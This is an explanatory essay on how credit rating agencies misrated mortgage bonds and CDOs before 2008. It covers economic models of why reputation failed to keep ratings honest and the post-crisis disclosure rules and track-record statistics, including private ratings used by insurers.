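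Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating of AAA mortgage bonds modest. Hull and White (2010), in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*, reached a similar view with a different method. They applied the agencies' criteria to see how large a AAA tranche a pool of mortgages could support. They concluded that the AAA ratings on RMBS were "not totally unreasonable", but that those on CDOs of BBB tranches could not be justified.

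A 2.3% loss is a good result for a bond portfolio in the worst housing crash since the 1930s, but it is about 1,400 times Moody's five-year benchmark for Aaa, which was 0.0016%. The loss built up over more than five years, but the benchmark for a longer period is only a few times higher.

That comparison is not quite fair to Moody's, because the benchmark is an average over good times and bad, while the 2.3% comes from a very bad time. Suppose AAA bonds lose 2.3% in a crash and nothing otherwise. Their expected loss is then 2.3% multiplied by the chance of a crash. For that to be as low as the benchmark of 0.0016%, a crash must happen no more than once in about 1,400 five-year periods, or once in 7,000 years. Nobody had grounds to believe that crashes were so rare, and American house prices had last fallen nationwide in the 1930s.

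In 2005, Bank B estimated a 5% chance of a somewhat milder fall. With that probability, the expected loss on AAA RMBS is 0.115%, which lies between Aa3 and A1 in Moody's five-year table. By this rough estimate, the typical AAA mortgage bond should have been rated three or four notches lower, which is a real error but a much smaller one than the mass downgrades suggest.

An average loss of $2.30 per $100 still mattered to anyone who had borrowed heavily to buy the bonds. It was more than the $1.60 of capital per $100 that the 2001 rule required banks to hold.

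Government support reduced the losses. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25% in September 2007 to almost zero by the end of 2008. It later bought more than $1 trillion of government-backed mortgage bonds, which lowered the cost of new mortgages. The Treasury kept Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lending after they nearly collapsed, and from 2009 a federal programme subsidised changes to the terms of loans that borrowers could not afford.

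Lower interest rates helped subprime bonds in particular, because a typical loan eventually switched to a rate about 6 percentage points above the market rate. On a $200,000 loan, the borrower owed 11.3%, or $22,600 a year in interest, when the market rate was 5.3%, and 6.5%, or $13,000, when it was 0.5%. Many contracts had a floor that stopped the rate from falling that far. In those cases the trust kept collecting high interest while paying its bondholders much less, which left more money to cover losses. Interest-rate swaps like the one in the Goldman deal offset part of that gain, and some of the subsidised loan changes reduced what bondholders received.

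Nobody can observe what the bonds would have lost without this support, but its effect on the verdict is fairly easy to bound. If the support halved the losses, AAA bonds would have lost 4.6% without it. At Bank B's probability, that is an expected loss of 0.23%, which is close to the A2 level and about one notch worse than before. The support cannot explain why RMBS did so much better than CDOs, since the same policies helped the loans underneath both.

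### Thousands of bonds, very few tests

The 72,461 RMBS tranches that Moody's rated did not fail or survive independently, so they provide much less evidence for judging the agency than the same number of independent outcomes would.

Suppose *n* bonds each fail with probability *p*, and the default correlation between any two of them is *c*. The share that fails then has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

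For *m* independent bonds, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

This is the same formula as Moody's diversity score, except that the pool is now everything an agency has rated. The result *m* is the effective sample size, the number of independent bonds that would tell an observer as much about the average failure rate:

| Bonds rated | Effective number if *c* = 0 | If *c* = 0.01 | If *c* = 0.1 |
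|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 72,461 | 72,461 | 99.9 | 10.0 |

When bond failures are correlated, rating more bonds eventually adds almost no information about the true failure rate. Suppose that rate is 5%. With 1,000 independent bonds, the observed rate will usually fall within 0.7 percentage points of it. If the failures instead have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 6.9 points, so an observed rate of zero or 12% would not be unusual.

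A small effective sample makes it easy to confuse good raters with bad ones. Suppose two agencies each rate 1,000 bonds AAA in every five-year period and promise that, on average, one bond in 1,000 will fail. Each period has a 5% chance of a housing crash. Without a crash, no bond from either agency fails. In a crash, 2% of the careful agency's bonds fail, so its average failure rate is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, as promised. The careless agency's bonds fail 60% of the time in a crash, so its average is 3%, or 30 times what it promised.

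In a quiet period both agencies have perfect records. The careless agency has about a four in five chance of getting through 20 years without a failure. If the crash comes in the first period, the careful agency has 20 failures instead of the one it had promised, and critics will accuse it of being 20 times too lenient. An investor who compared the careful agency's record after a crash with the careless agency's record before one would wrongly choose the careless agency.

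One crash is still enough to reject the AAA ratings on CDO bonds. If these bonds lose 59% in a crash, such a crash would have to come no more than about once in 37,000 five-year periods for the ratings to be right. Correlation can't justify the ratings, because it makes losses arrive together but does not change their average. The case against the RMBS ratings is weaker because it depends more on how likely the crash was.

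One crash provides much less evidence about that probability. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a crash at 5% per five-year period and another puts it at 1%. A crash is five times as likely on the first analyst's view, so it should shift opinion towards that view, but not overwhelmingly. Ten periods without a crash, or 50 years, are only 1.5 times as likely on the second analyst's view.

### What a fair score would use

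Comparing bonds of the same vintage removes much of the luck, because they all faced the same housing market. If an agency gave one 2006 deal better ratings than another, the better-rated bonds should have lost less. The comparison has to be between deals because the payment rules fix the order of losses within a single deal, so the agency deserves no credit for getting that order right.

A severe crash can also leave little evidence of whether the ratings ranked tranches correctly. Among the 2006 CDOs, AA tranches lost 99% on average and BBB tranches 96%, so there is almost no difference to compare. How long each tranche took to fail might still be informative. Within the AAA grade, Cordell and colleagues found that CDO bonds paying investors a wider margin later lost more, even after they controlled for the assets, the year and the amount of subordination. Sellers and investors had priced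 a difference in risk that the AAA rating did not show.

Checking rank order doesn't reveal an error common to every bond, because an agency can rank bonds perfectly while underestimating all their losses by a factor of ten. Comparing agencies with each other has the same weakness. The agencies used similar models, so each looked acceptable beside the others. In Cordell and colleagues' data, 1,306 of the 1,840 AAA CDO bonds had ratings from Moody's and S&P alone. After the same kind of controls, these did no better or worse than the 364 that all three agencies had rated.

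To find a shared mistake, an observer needs to know what the agency expected under different conditions. An agency could publish, with each rating, the losses it expects if house prices rise by 5% a year, stay flat or fall by 5% a year. After a few years, an observer would compare the actual losses with the forecast for the actual change in house prices.

Lehman Brothers published forecasts of this kind in 2005, and *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, a commentary on the work of Foote and colleagues, calls them its most striking evidence. Lehman is Bank B in the earlier study. It would score well on the losses it forecast if prices fell, but badly on the probability it gave that fall. S&P would fail outright on its loss forecasts, which were small even for a harsh downturn. An ordinary track record would have shown these two different mistakes as the same bad result.

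If shared optimism about house prices explains most of the bad decisions, as Foote and colleagues argue, anyone scoring the ratings should allow for the fall in prices before assigning blame. But this could excuse too much, because house prices depended partly on how easily people could borrow. Generous ratings made borrowing easier, so the agencies helped cause the condition they would cite as an excuse. An agency could also find a new excuse after every failure, such as interest rates or fraud. When it issues a rating, it should therefore have to name the conditions that would excuse a failure and give a probability for each.

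Those probabilities can only be checked over several housing cycles. If an agency's 1,000 bonds are spread evenly over five unrelated cycles, and the default correlation within each is 0.1, the effective sample size is 48, compared with 10 for a single cycle. Waiting for five national cycles would take many decades, and by then the agency would have replaced the models and most of the analysts that produced the early ratings. Busts in single regions or other countries can substitute for some of the national cycles if the loans are similar enough.

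## Why reputation did not keep ratings honest: the economic models

When accused of bias, the agencies usually replied that it would lose them money. If an agency's top-rated bonds failed, investors would stop trusting it, issuers would stop hiring it, and the lost business would far outweigh a few extra fees. Lost trust does sometimes ruin a firm, as when the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

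Whether the threat works depends on its size. An agency that cares only about profit will inflate a rating if

extra fee > chance of exposure × discounted future profit lost.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) derives a version of this condition in which the chance of exposure depends on how sure the agency is that a bond is bad, multiplied by how often bad bonds default. Suppose an agency is 80% sure that a bond is bad, and bad bonds default 10% of the time. Calling the bond good then carries an 8% chance of exposure. If the agency has $1 billion of future profit to lose, doing so is worthwhile only for an extra fee above $80 million. If a boom cuts the default rate to 2%, that threshold drops to $16 million.

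### One downturn exposes everything

That calculation treats each rating separately, but a fall in house prices exposes years of ratings at once. The arithmetic below is an illustration with invented numbers and isn't taken from any of the published models.

A hypothetical agency earns $100 million a year and discounts future profit at 10% a year, so its business is worth $1 billion. Each deal it rates lasts five years. Inflated ratings look fine until a downturn, which has a 5% chance of arriving in any year. A downturn exposes any inflated ratings still outstanding, and if any are exposed, the agency loses all its future profit. Inflating this year's ratings would bring in an extra $60 million.

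If the agency's earlier ratings are sound, inflating this year's puts the business at risk in each of the next five years. The expected cost is the sum, over years *t* = 1 to 5, of

0.05 × 0.95^(*t* − 1) × $1 billion / 1.1^*t*,

which comes to $173 million. The agency should stay honest.

If the agency already inflated last year's ratings, a downturn in any of the next four years will ruin it whatever it does now, so inflating this year's ratings adds risk only in the fifth year. The expected cost is 0.05 × 0.95⁴ × $1 billion / 1.1⁵, or about $25 million, which is less than the agency gains by inflating. If it also expects to inflate next year's ratings, even that cost disappears, because a downturn in the fifth year would then ruin it anyway.

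Last year's ratings need not have been dishonest. An agency that discovers it made an innocent mistake faces the same calculation.

The threat weakens again if the other agencies have inflated their ratings too. Investors who have lost faith in all of them may have no one else to turn to. Suppose an agency exposed along with its rivals loses only a fifth of its future profit:

| Last year's ratings | Rivals' ratings | Expected cost of inflating this year's | Does a $60 million gain justify it? |
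|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | $173 million | No |
| Inflated | Sound | $25 million | Yes |
| Sound | Inflated | $35 million | Yes |
| Inflated | Inflated | $5 million | Yes |

An agency with a clean record therefore earns more by doing what its rivals do, whether they rate honestly or inflate their ratings, so a market can settle into either pattern.

The one-fifth figure is a guess, but the real loss was clearly far from total. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of this research, notes that the major agencies remained very powerful after losing their reputation. Frank Partnoy, a law professor and longtime critic of the agencies, still described them as "huge" in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017). Arthur Andersen's clients, by contrast, could move to four other large auditors. An agency in 2006 could not have been sure it would survive a general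 failure, but it could see that investors had few alternatives.

### Late exposure and the seller's fee

A delay in exposing bad ratings does not by itself give an agency a reason to rate a bond too highly. If investors paid for ratings, the agency would earn no more from a favourable rating than from an unfavourable one, although it might still be careless.

Payment by the seller need not cause bias either, if mistakes come to light quickly. In the example above, a 90% chance of exposure within a year would raise the expected cost of inflating ratings to more than $800 million. The problem is seller payment combined with slow exposure, because the agency gets the extra fee now and may bear the cost only years later, if a downturn comes.

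Investors also had few ways to catch rating mistakes before defaults revealed them. A company's bonds depend on its whole business, and an analyst can check their rating against the company's published accounts. But the prospectus for a structured product often gave only general, aggregated information about the underlying loans, according to *Believe Only What You See*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper.

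### Building a reputation and spending it

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents the best-known model of an agency exploiting its own reputation. The model has one agency, which may be either committed to honesty or opportunistic, and investors cannot tell which. A project with a bad rating gets no funding and pays no fee. The fee for a good rating rises with the agency's reputation.

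An opportunistic agency has some reason to be honest while it is earning trust, because a better reputation brings higher fees later. Once investors trust it enough, a good rating is worth so much that the agency gives one to every project. This happens only if complex products are a major source of its income. If enough of its income comes from elsewhere, the fear of losing that business keeps it honest.

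So an agency should become laxer as it gains trust, even if the economy doesn't change, and stricter after it loses trust, to win it back. Baghai and Becker studied a case of lost trust in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*. After a procedural mistake, S&P was shut out of much of the market for rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages. It then eased its standards relative to other agencies instead, and recovered some of the business.

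That is the opposite of what the model predicts. S&P's mistake was procedural, so investors may not have concluded that its ratings were inflated. But the case suggests that an agency short of work may try to win back issuers rather than investors.

The evidence on income also fits the model poorly. Moody's earned $208 million from rating RMBS and CDOs in 2006, and its total ratings revenue in 2007 was about $1.8 billion. Mortgage products brought in roughly an eighth of its ratings revenue, although it rated other complex products as well. If Moody's had feared losing the rest of its business, it should have had a strong reason to keep its ratings honest. Perhaps its managers did not expect to lose corporate clients over a failure in mortgages, or perhaps they never thought they were taking this risk.

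Mathis and colleagues offer some support of their own, finding that the AAA share of subprime RMBS had risen over the previous eight years, other things being equal. But Ashcraft and colleagues, using a more detailed measure of risk, found that standards tightened until the end of 2004 and loosened only afterwards.

### Why good analysts are worth less in a boom

*Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) explains falling standards without assuming that anyone lies. In its model, a rating agency decides how much to spend on analysts. Every analyst recognises a good investment, but a weaker analyst is more likely to mistake a bad one for good. The agency earns a fee only when it gives a good rating, and if a bond with that rating defaults, investors abandon the agency permanently.

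When this agency catches a bad deal, it loses a fee but protects its future profit. Suppose the fee is $1 million, a bad deal has a 10% chance of default, and a default would wipe out $50 million of discounted future profit. Catching the deal is worth 10% × $50 million − $1 million, or $4 million. If a boom raises the fee to $1.2 million and cuts the chance of default to 3%, catching it is worth only $0.3 million. In a boom there are also fewer bad deals to catch, and banks bid up analysts' pay.

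In this model, ratings are always less accurate in booms if each period's economic conditions are independent of the last period's. The effect is stronger if a recession tends to follow a boom, because the agency then has less future business to protect, and weaker if booms tend to last.

The decline in RMBS standards from 2005 to 2007 fits this account, but it also fits the other models of reputation. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model differs from the others in the role it gives to staff. They cite press reports that banks offered million-dollar pay packages to rating analysts, and an October 2006 email in which an S&P employee complained of severe understaffing and a "downward spiral" in morale and analytical quality. Staff shortages can explain poor checking and neglected surveillance, but they explain less well why an agency would overrule its own CDO model, nearly always in the issuer's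 favour.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also predict that when one agency becomes more careful, its rival becomes less careful. The more careful agency is less likely to fail and leave the market to its rival, so the rival has less reason to be careful. They knew of no test of this prediction. The later finding that CDO raters became more generous when a competitor was more lenient suggests the opposite, but it isn't a direct test, because the agencies in the model rate different products and don't compete for the same deal.

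### Investors who take ratings at face value

Investors who know that sellers pay for ratings can discount the ratings. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, sophisticated investors recognize an inflated rating, while trusting investors believe whatever the agency publishes. A trusting investor might be a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the bonds perform.

The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and never buys a bad one. A good rating persuades trusting investors to buy twice as much, so the issuer will pay more for it when more investors are trusting. When enough of them are, the fee exceeds what the agency expects to lose from damage to its reputation, and the agency rates everything as good. Bolton and colleagues argue that booms lead to this because investors check less, which raises the fee, and bonds default less, which lowers the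 expected loss.

A more accurate method of analysis has two opposing effects on an agency's incentive to inflate ratings. Trusting investors will pay more for bonds the agency calls good, which makes inflating ratings more profitable. But when the agency privately concludes that a bond is bad, it is more often right, so it is more likely to be caught if it calls the bond good.

The share of trusting investors distinguishes this model, but nobody has measured it directly. The nearest evidence comes from prices. Adelino, whose work Bolton and colleagues cite, found that initial yields helped predict the later performance of mortgage tranches rated below AAA, but not of AAA tranches. This is consistent with AAA buyers relying on the rating alone. Yet AAA CDO bonds that paid a wider margin later lost more, and investors in mortgage bonds demanded extra yield from large issuers. Many AAA buyers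 were probably trusting, as the model assumes, but some looked beyond the rating.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, also assume that investors do not correct for bias, but in their model every agency is honest. An issuer can obtain one or two preliminary ratings and choose which to publish. Each rating is right on average, and ratings differ more for more complex bonds.

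In the earlier example of shopping among three honest agencies, the errors had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lowest estimate of the subordination needed was about 2.5 points too low on average. For a simpler bond, where the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the lowest estimate would be 0.4 points too low. With five agencies rating the complex bond, it would be 3.5 points too low.

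The issuer also has a reason to publish both ratings, because a second opinion reduces investors' uncertainty and so raises the price they will pay. But it hides the less favourable rating when the two are far enough apart. An issuer that plans to shop around may prefer a more complex bond, which gives it a wider range of ratings to pick from. However, investors ignore extremely unreliable ratings, so an issuer has no reason to buy them.

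This explains well why investors could take so long to notice that ratings were biased. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, mostly on simple bonds, for which shopping around made little difference. Investors who judged by that history would reasonably have believed that ratings were unbiased. They would have needed a long run of results on complex bonds to learn otherwise.

The model's distinctive prediction is that each agency's ratings, including those it never published, should be right on average. The evidence from CDOs goes against this, because at least one agency usually rated more of a deal AAA than its own rating model supported. Shopping is also a weak explanation for AAA mortgage bonds, since nearly all of them had two or more ratings. The poor performance of low-documentation deals fits the model, but it has other explanations.

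Both models imply that adding agencies can make matters worse, because an issuer with more ratings to choose from can more easily find a favourable one. Evidence from other markets is mixed. Jeon and Lovo report that S&P and Moody's gave higher and less informative ratings to corporate bonds as Fitch became a serious competitor. But when S&P began rating insurers, it applied stricter standards than the firm that had monopolised that business. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, adding agencies can improve or worsen ratings, depending on how much the agencies value future profit.

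### Investors who need the grade

An investor may also want an AAA rating without believing it. Under the 2001 capital rule, a bank needed $6.40 less capital to hold $100 of AAA mortgage bonds than to hold $100 of BBB bonds. If capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than other funding, the higher rating saves it 64 cents a year per $100. The bank can share that saving with the issuer by paying more for the bond, and the issuer can share it with the rating agency.

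Opp, Opp and Harris, in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model an agency whose ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat a bond. Unlike the agencies in the reputation models, this agency can commit to a rating policy in advance, so it is not tempted to depart from that policy later. If the regulatory benefit of a high rating is large enough, the agency's most profitable policy is to stop gathering information and give high ratings. With a smaller benefit, regulation may make ratings more or less informative. Either way, it increases the volume of highly rated bonds.

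A high rating should therefore raise a bond's price even if it gives investors no new information. A study by Kisgen and Strahan, described by Jeon and Lovo, provides good evidence that it does. In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service, and its ratings began to count for regulatory purposes. This affected the yields on bonds it had rated, most strongly near the boundary between investment grade and junk, where the rules matter most.

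This shows that ratings had regulatory value, but not that agencies lowered their standards to supply it. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, go further and argue that the trouble comes from regulators' reliance on ratings. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay for them.

Regulation alone does not seem to explain the failure. Regulators also relied on the ratings of corporate bonds, but fewer than 1% of corporate bonds were AAA, compared with about 60% of structured products worldwide. A bank can keep adjusting a pool of loans until most of it qualifies as AAA, but a company cannot easily reorganise itself to earn that rating. Regulation also does not explain why standards for mortgage bonds tightened until 2004 and then loosened, because the main capital rule did not change.

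### Agencies that believe their own numbers

The reputation models assume that investors can tell which agencies deserve punishment. Bolton and colleagues suppose that, after a default, investors know whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. In reality, the agencies could blame an unforeseen housing crash, and investors had no simple way to prove otherwise. The model therefore overstates the power of reputation, yet even in the model the agency still inflates ratings.

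These models also give a limited picture of a general crash. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not clearly distinguish risk specific to one bond from risk that affects the whole market. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, the agency loses everything after a single default, so it has no old ratings that might fail together. Adding them would probably make reputation an even weaker check on ratings, as the arithmetic above suggests.

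An agency is also made up of people whose interests can differ from the firm's. A manager who gains a client this year may have left by the time the rating fails, so this year's bonus may matter more to that manager than the firm's future profit.

A larger gap is that an agency may sincerely believe its ratings. Its behaviour depends on how likely it thinks exposure is. In the worked example, an agency that put the yearly risk of a downturn at 0.5% instead of 5% would see an expected cost of only $19 million, less than the $60 million on offer. It would relax its standards without thinking it was gambling with its reputation.

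The idea that agencies exploited their reputations before the boom ended is hard to reconcile with managers sincerely expecting it to last. Such managers would have expected more future business, and the desire to protect it should have made them more careful. But they would also have thought exposure less likely, and the models do not establish which effect was larger.

Concern for reputation can even discourage an agency from giving a warning. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which an agency wants to appear well informed but is unsure of its own analysis. If almost everyone expects a bond to be safe, the agency ignores its private doubts and calls the bond safe, because that rating is most likely to match the outcome.

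## Publishing track records after 2008 and what they can show

Reputation can discipline an agency only if investors can find out that its ratings were bad. Before the crisis, they had little evidence for judging this. The 2006 Act required agencies to publish performance statistics, but each agency could choose how to calculate them, and in most cases only paying subscribers could see the histories of individual ratings. After 2008, regulators in the United States and Europe required agencies to publish much more performance data in a standard form.

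### What American agencies have to publish

Under Rule 17g-1, a rating agency files a form to register with the SEC and updates it every year. The form includes tables for each class of rating, covering the past one, three and ten years. For the three-year table, the agency groups every rating that was outstanding three years earlier by its grade at that time. It then counts how many kept that grade, how many moved to each other grade, how many bonds defaulted, how many the issuers repaid, and how many ratings the agency withdrew for other reasons. All 11 agencies registered with the SEC in 2026 use this method.

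Averages can obscure how individual ratings performed, so the SEC also wanted the histories of individual ratings. In February 2009 it amended Rule 17g-2, on record-keeping, to make agencies publish these histories for a random 10% of issuer-paid ratings. A sample that small can easily miss rare failures. If five bonds fail, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of them. Later that year the SEC extended the requirement to every rating first issued since June 26, 2007.

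The requirement is now in Rule 17g-7 (eCFR, *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*). As of June 2026, the rule requires agencies to post the histories online for free and update them monthly. They can wait up to 12 months before including a rating action if the issuer paid for the rating, and up to 24 months otherwise. Under the 12-month limit, the mass downgrades of July 2007 could have stayed out of the files until July 2008.

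The histories also start too late to cover the crisis. According to the SEC's *Rating History Files Publication Guide* (2016), agencies don't have to include a rating unless it was outstanding on June 15, 2012 or issued later. Suppose an agency cut a mortgage bond from AAA to CCC in 2008. If the bond still had that rating in June 2012, its history can begin at CCC. If the bond had lost everything and the agency had withdrawn its rating by then, it doesn't have to appear.

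Rule 17g-7 also requires agencies to publish a form with each new rating and each later change. The form must list the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong, with examples of how much each one matters. It must also state who paid for the rating, the expected probability of default, the expected loss if default happens, and any limits on the historical data. For a structured product, it must include the assumed correlation between defaults. A form like this for a 2006 CDO should have listed house prices and correlation among its five assumptions. These forms come fairly close to the conditional forecasts that would make ratings easier to judge, but the agency chooses which market conditions to discuss.

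Since 2010, Rule 17g-5 has let rating agencies check a rival's rating of a structured product. A bank that hires an agency to rate one must post the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website open to other registered agencies. A rival could then publish its own rating and expose a lenient one. But nobody pays the rival for this work, and an agency that accesses this information for ten or more deals in a year must promise to rate at least a tenth of them. Agencies seem to have used this access rarely, and more for critical commentary than for full ratings.

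The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required the SEC to examine every rating agency each year and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. It also removed the agencies' exemption from liability for errors in public offering documents, but this had little practical effect. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in those documents, which threatened to halt sales of new asset-backed bonds. Within days, the SEC's staff said issuers could leave the ratings out.

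Congress kept the ban on regulating the substance of ratings, so the annual examinations test whether an agency follows its own procedures. The SEC (2025) stresses that registration is not a "seal of approval". The examinations still find real problems. At one agency, several rating committees over about five years failed to notice that they had not applied all the relevant methods to a borrower.

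Examiners also found that one of the three large agencies had for several years left a significant number of ratings in one category out of its public histories. It is a little worrying that this lasted so long, because anyone using the files to check the agency's record in that category should have had a good chance of noticing.

### The European database

The European Union has its markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), calculate the statistics. Agencies send ESMA their rating data, and ESMA publishes each agency's default and transition rates in a free central database. Users can choose the period and the type of rating. This makes it harder for an agency to pick a flattering period or method, though ESMA still depends on the agencies to send complete data. Since late 2016, ESMA has also run a website that shows individual ratings.

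European law leaves out private ratings, which an agency produces for one client and does not publish. An agency can therefore have a large and growing business that does not appear in the database.

### Reading a record of 48,123 ratings

The smaller agency KBRA publishes a study of how its ratings have performed. These are the main totals for 2011–2025:

| Outcome | Number of ratings | Share of all ratings |
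|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 48,123 | 100% |
| Fell to CCC+ or lower | 775 | 1.6% |
| Fell to D (default) | 153 | 0.3% |
| Fell to D from an initial investment grade | 63 | 0.13% |
| Fell to D from a lower initial grade | 90 | 0.19% |

KBRA's default rate of 0.3% is a share of everything it rated in 15 years, including bonds rated in the last few weeks of 2025, which had had little time to default. If KBRA's business had grown by 20% a year, 45% of the ratings would be less than three years old. A fairer test would follow the ratings from one year for a fixed time, as the SEC's tables do.

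The two bottom rows also make defaults look only slightly more common among the lower-rated bonds, because both figures are shares of all 48,123 ratings rather than of each group. If three-quarters of the ratings started at investment grade, 0.17% of those defaulted, compared with 0.75% of the others. If nine-tenths did, the figures are 0.15% and 1.9%. The totals alone can't show how well KBRA's grades separated safe bonds from risky ones.

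KBRA's record also starts after the crisis. It covers the 2020 recession, which was deep but short, and governments and central banks gave borrowers a lot of help. The record is consistent with accurate ratings, but so was S&P's record on AAA mortgage bonds as late as September 2007. Bonds also tend to default together, so the 48,123 ratings provide far fewer than 48,123 independent tests.

### Good records without good ratings

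Calm years make every agency's record look better, but some other causes, such as withdrawn ratings, are harder to see. Suppose an agency rated 1,000 bonds BBB three years ago, and since then 10 have defaulted and the agency has withdrawn its ratings on 100 others. The table shows a default rate of 1%. If 20 of those 100 bonds defaulted after the agency withdrew their ratings, the true rate is 3%.

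Most ratings are withdrawn for harmless reasons, such as a merger. But agencies also withdraw ratings when a borrower stops supplying financial information, and a borrower in trouble may have good reason to stop. The SEC's examiners found that one small agency had kept a rating although it had received no financial information for three quarters. If an agency keeps the rating in such a case, the grade may be out of date, but if it withdraws the rating, its track record may omit a later default.

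Under Rule 17g-7, agencies must say whether they withdrew a rating because of a default, because the issuer had repaid the debt, or for another reason. Readers can therefore calculate a range for the default rate, which in the example is 1% to 11%, depending on what happened to the 100 bonds. The range is too wide to be much use, but it shows that the 1% figure is weak evidence of the true default rate.

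Combining an agency's older products with a new one can also hide the new one's failures. If 10,000 familiar bonds default 0.1% of the time and 500 new ones default 2% of the time, the combined rate is only 0.19%. The SEC reduces this problem by requiring separate figures for RMBS, CDOs and several other types of structured product. But subprime bonds would have shared the RMBS category with much safer mortgage bonds. Anything that doesn't fit the named types goes into "other structured finance products", so a new kind of bond may be grouped with unrelated products. A new kind of bond also has no ten-year record of its own.

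Refinancing can also make a track record look better than it should, as it did with subprime loans. Borrowers in commercial property often repay most of a loan in one large payment at the end of its term. According to the SEC's report, banks packaged many such loans from 2013 and 2014 into bonds, and the loans came due when interest rates were higher and many offices stood empty. A ten-year loan could have had a perfect record for nine years without anyone testing whether the borrower could refinance it.

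Slow monitoring can also make ratings look more stable than they should. KBRA reported in 2025 that its private ratings of structured products had a stability ratio of 97.7%, compared with 96% for its public ones. The higher ratio could reflect more accurate ratings or slower monitoring, since an agency that never reviewed its old ratings would score 100%.

### Did the reforms improve ratings?

The best-known study of Dodd-Frank's effect, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found no evidence that they had become more accurate. After the law, agencies gave lower ratings and more often gave poor ratings to companies that did not later default. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades gave them less information than before.

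The three economists concluded that the agencies were protecting their reputations. An agency that expects more blame for missing a default than for a false alarm will give lower ratings even if it has learned nothing new. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which is where the economists expected S&P and Moody's to have more reputation to lose. Their data covered only the first couple of years after the law, before the current disclosure rules existed. The crisis had also given agencies a reason to be cautious. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of threatening punishment than about the effects of publishing track records.

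Studies of structured products found less caution. Flynn and Ghent (2018) looked at agencies that began rating these products, including bonds backed by commercial mortgages, after the crisis. These newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies, even though the large agencies' poor reputations might have let a newcomer win business by being strict. The established agencies also became more generous where the newcomers gained market share. S&P's decision to ease its standards after losing commercial mortgage business, described earlier, fits the same pattern.

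More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls, so a downgrade immediately costs the agency's client money. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower, and slower to do so, when a downgrade would raise its borrowing costs. The effect was stronger for an agency's most profitable clients, and it persisted after the agencies' settlements with the US government.

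Banks that made these loans charged extra for the risk that the ratings were too generous, and they sold such loans more often. Investors who bought the loans later demanded less compensation for that risk. Discouragingly, publication did not remove the bias even in corporate ratings, which have long public histories and many readers.

These studies do not isolate the effect of publishing histories, because the SEC introduced its disclosure rules at about the same time as new examinations and new threats of liability. But outsiders would have a harder time finding some kinds of bias without the published data.

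Market prices can reveal rating errors much sooner than defaults do. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models investors who trade a borrower's credit risk after an agency publishes its rating. If the price suggests much more risk than the rating does, the error is visible years before any default. Better-informed trading gives the agency more reason to be accurate. Market prices would help least with bonds that hardly trade and ratings that few people can see.

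### Ratings that outsiders cannot see

An agency gives a private letter rating only to the issuer or to selected investors. It leaves the rating off its website and out of its widely distributed data, so outsiders can't compare the grade with how the bond later performed. Rule 17g-7 requires the agency to provide a form listing its assumptions, but only to people who can see the rating, so the rule doesn't help outsiders much.

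American life insurers are the main users of private ratings. Drexler and Polacek (2026) report in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, that the insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew about tenfold after 2017, to $478 billion in 2025. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Two of them, Egan-Jones and KBRA, issue the majority.

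Insurers have a decent reason to want privacy, because some borrowers do not want to publish their finances. But insurers also need less capital for bonds with better ratings, and a 2021 reform made small differences in rating more valuable. Under the old rules, an insurer needed $390,000 of capital for $100 million of bonds rated anywhere from AAA to A-. It now needs $160,000 if they are rated AAA and $1.02 million if they are rated A-.

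Drexler and Polacek describe private ratings as ones that investors pay for. An insurer that wants to reduce its capital requirement has much the same interest in a generous rating as the seller of the bond. Having investors pay may therefore not remove the conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model, although people often suggest it as a cure and earlier researchers had found investor-paid ratings stricter.

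State insurance regulators, who coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), can see more about private ratings than the public can. Since 2022, the NAIC has required insurers to submit the rating agency's reasoning for each private rating. From 2024, an insurer that could not do so had to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC. Since January 2026, the NAIC has been able to challenge a rating it finds unreasonable. The NAIC also published a public warning about inflated private ratings in June 2024, but withdrew it in May 2025 after the rating agencies objected to each other's positions.

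### The 2026 dispute

Economists Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School revived the argument with their 2026 working paper *Rating Without Market Discipline*. They compared privately and publicly rated bonds that had the same regulatory grade. The privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss, according to the Bermuda newspaper The Royal Gazette. The loss rates were below 1%, but the economy was doing fairly well at the time.

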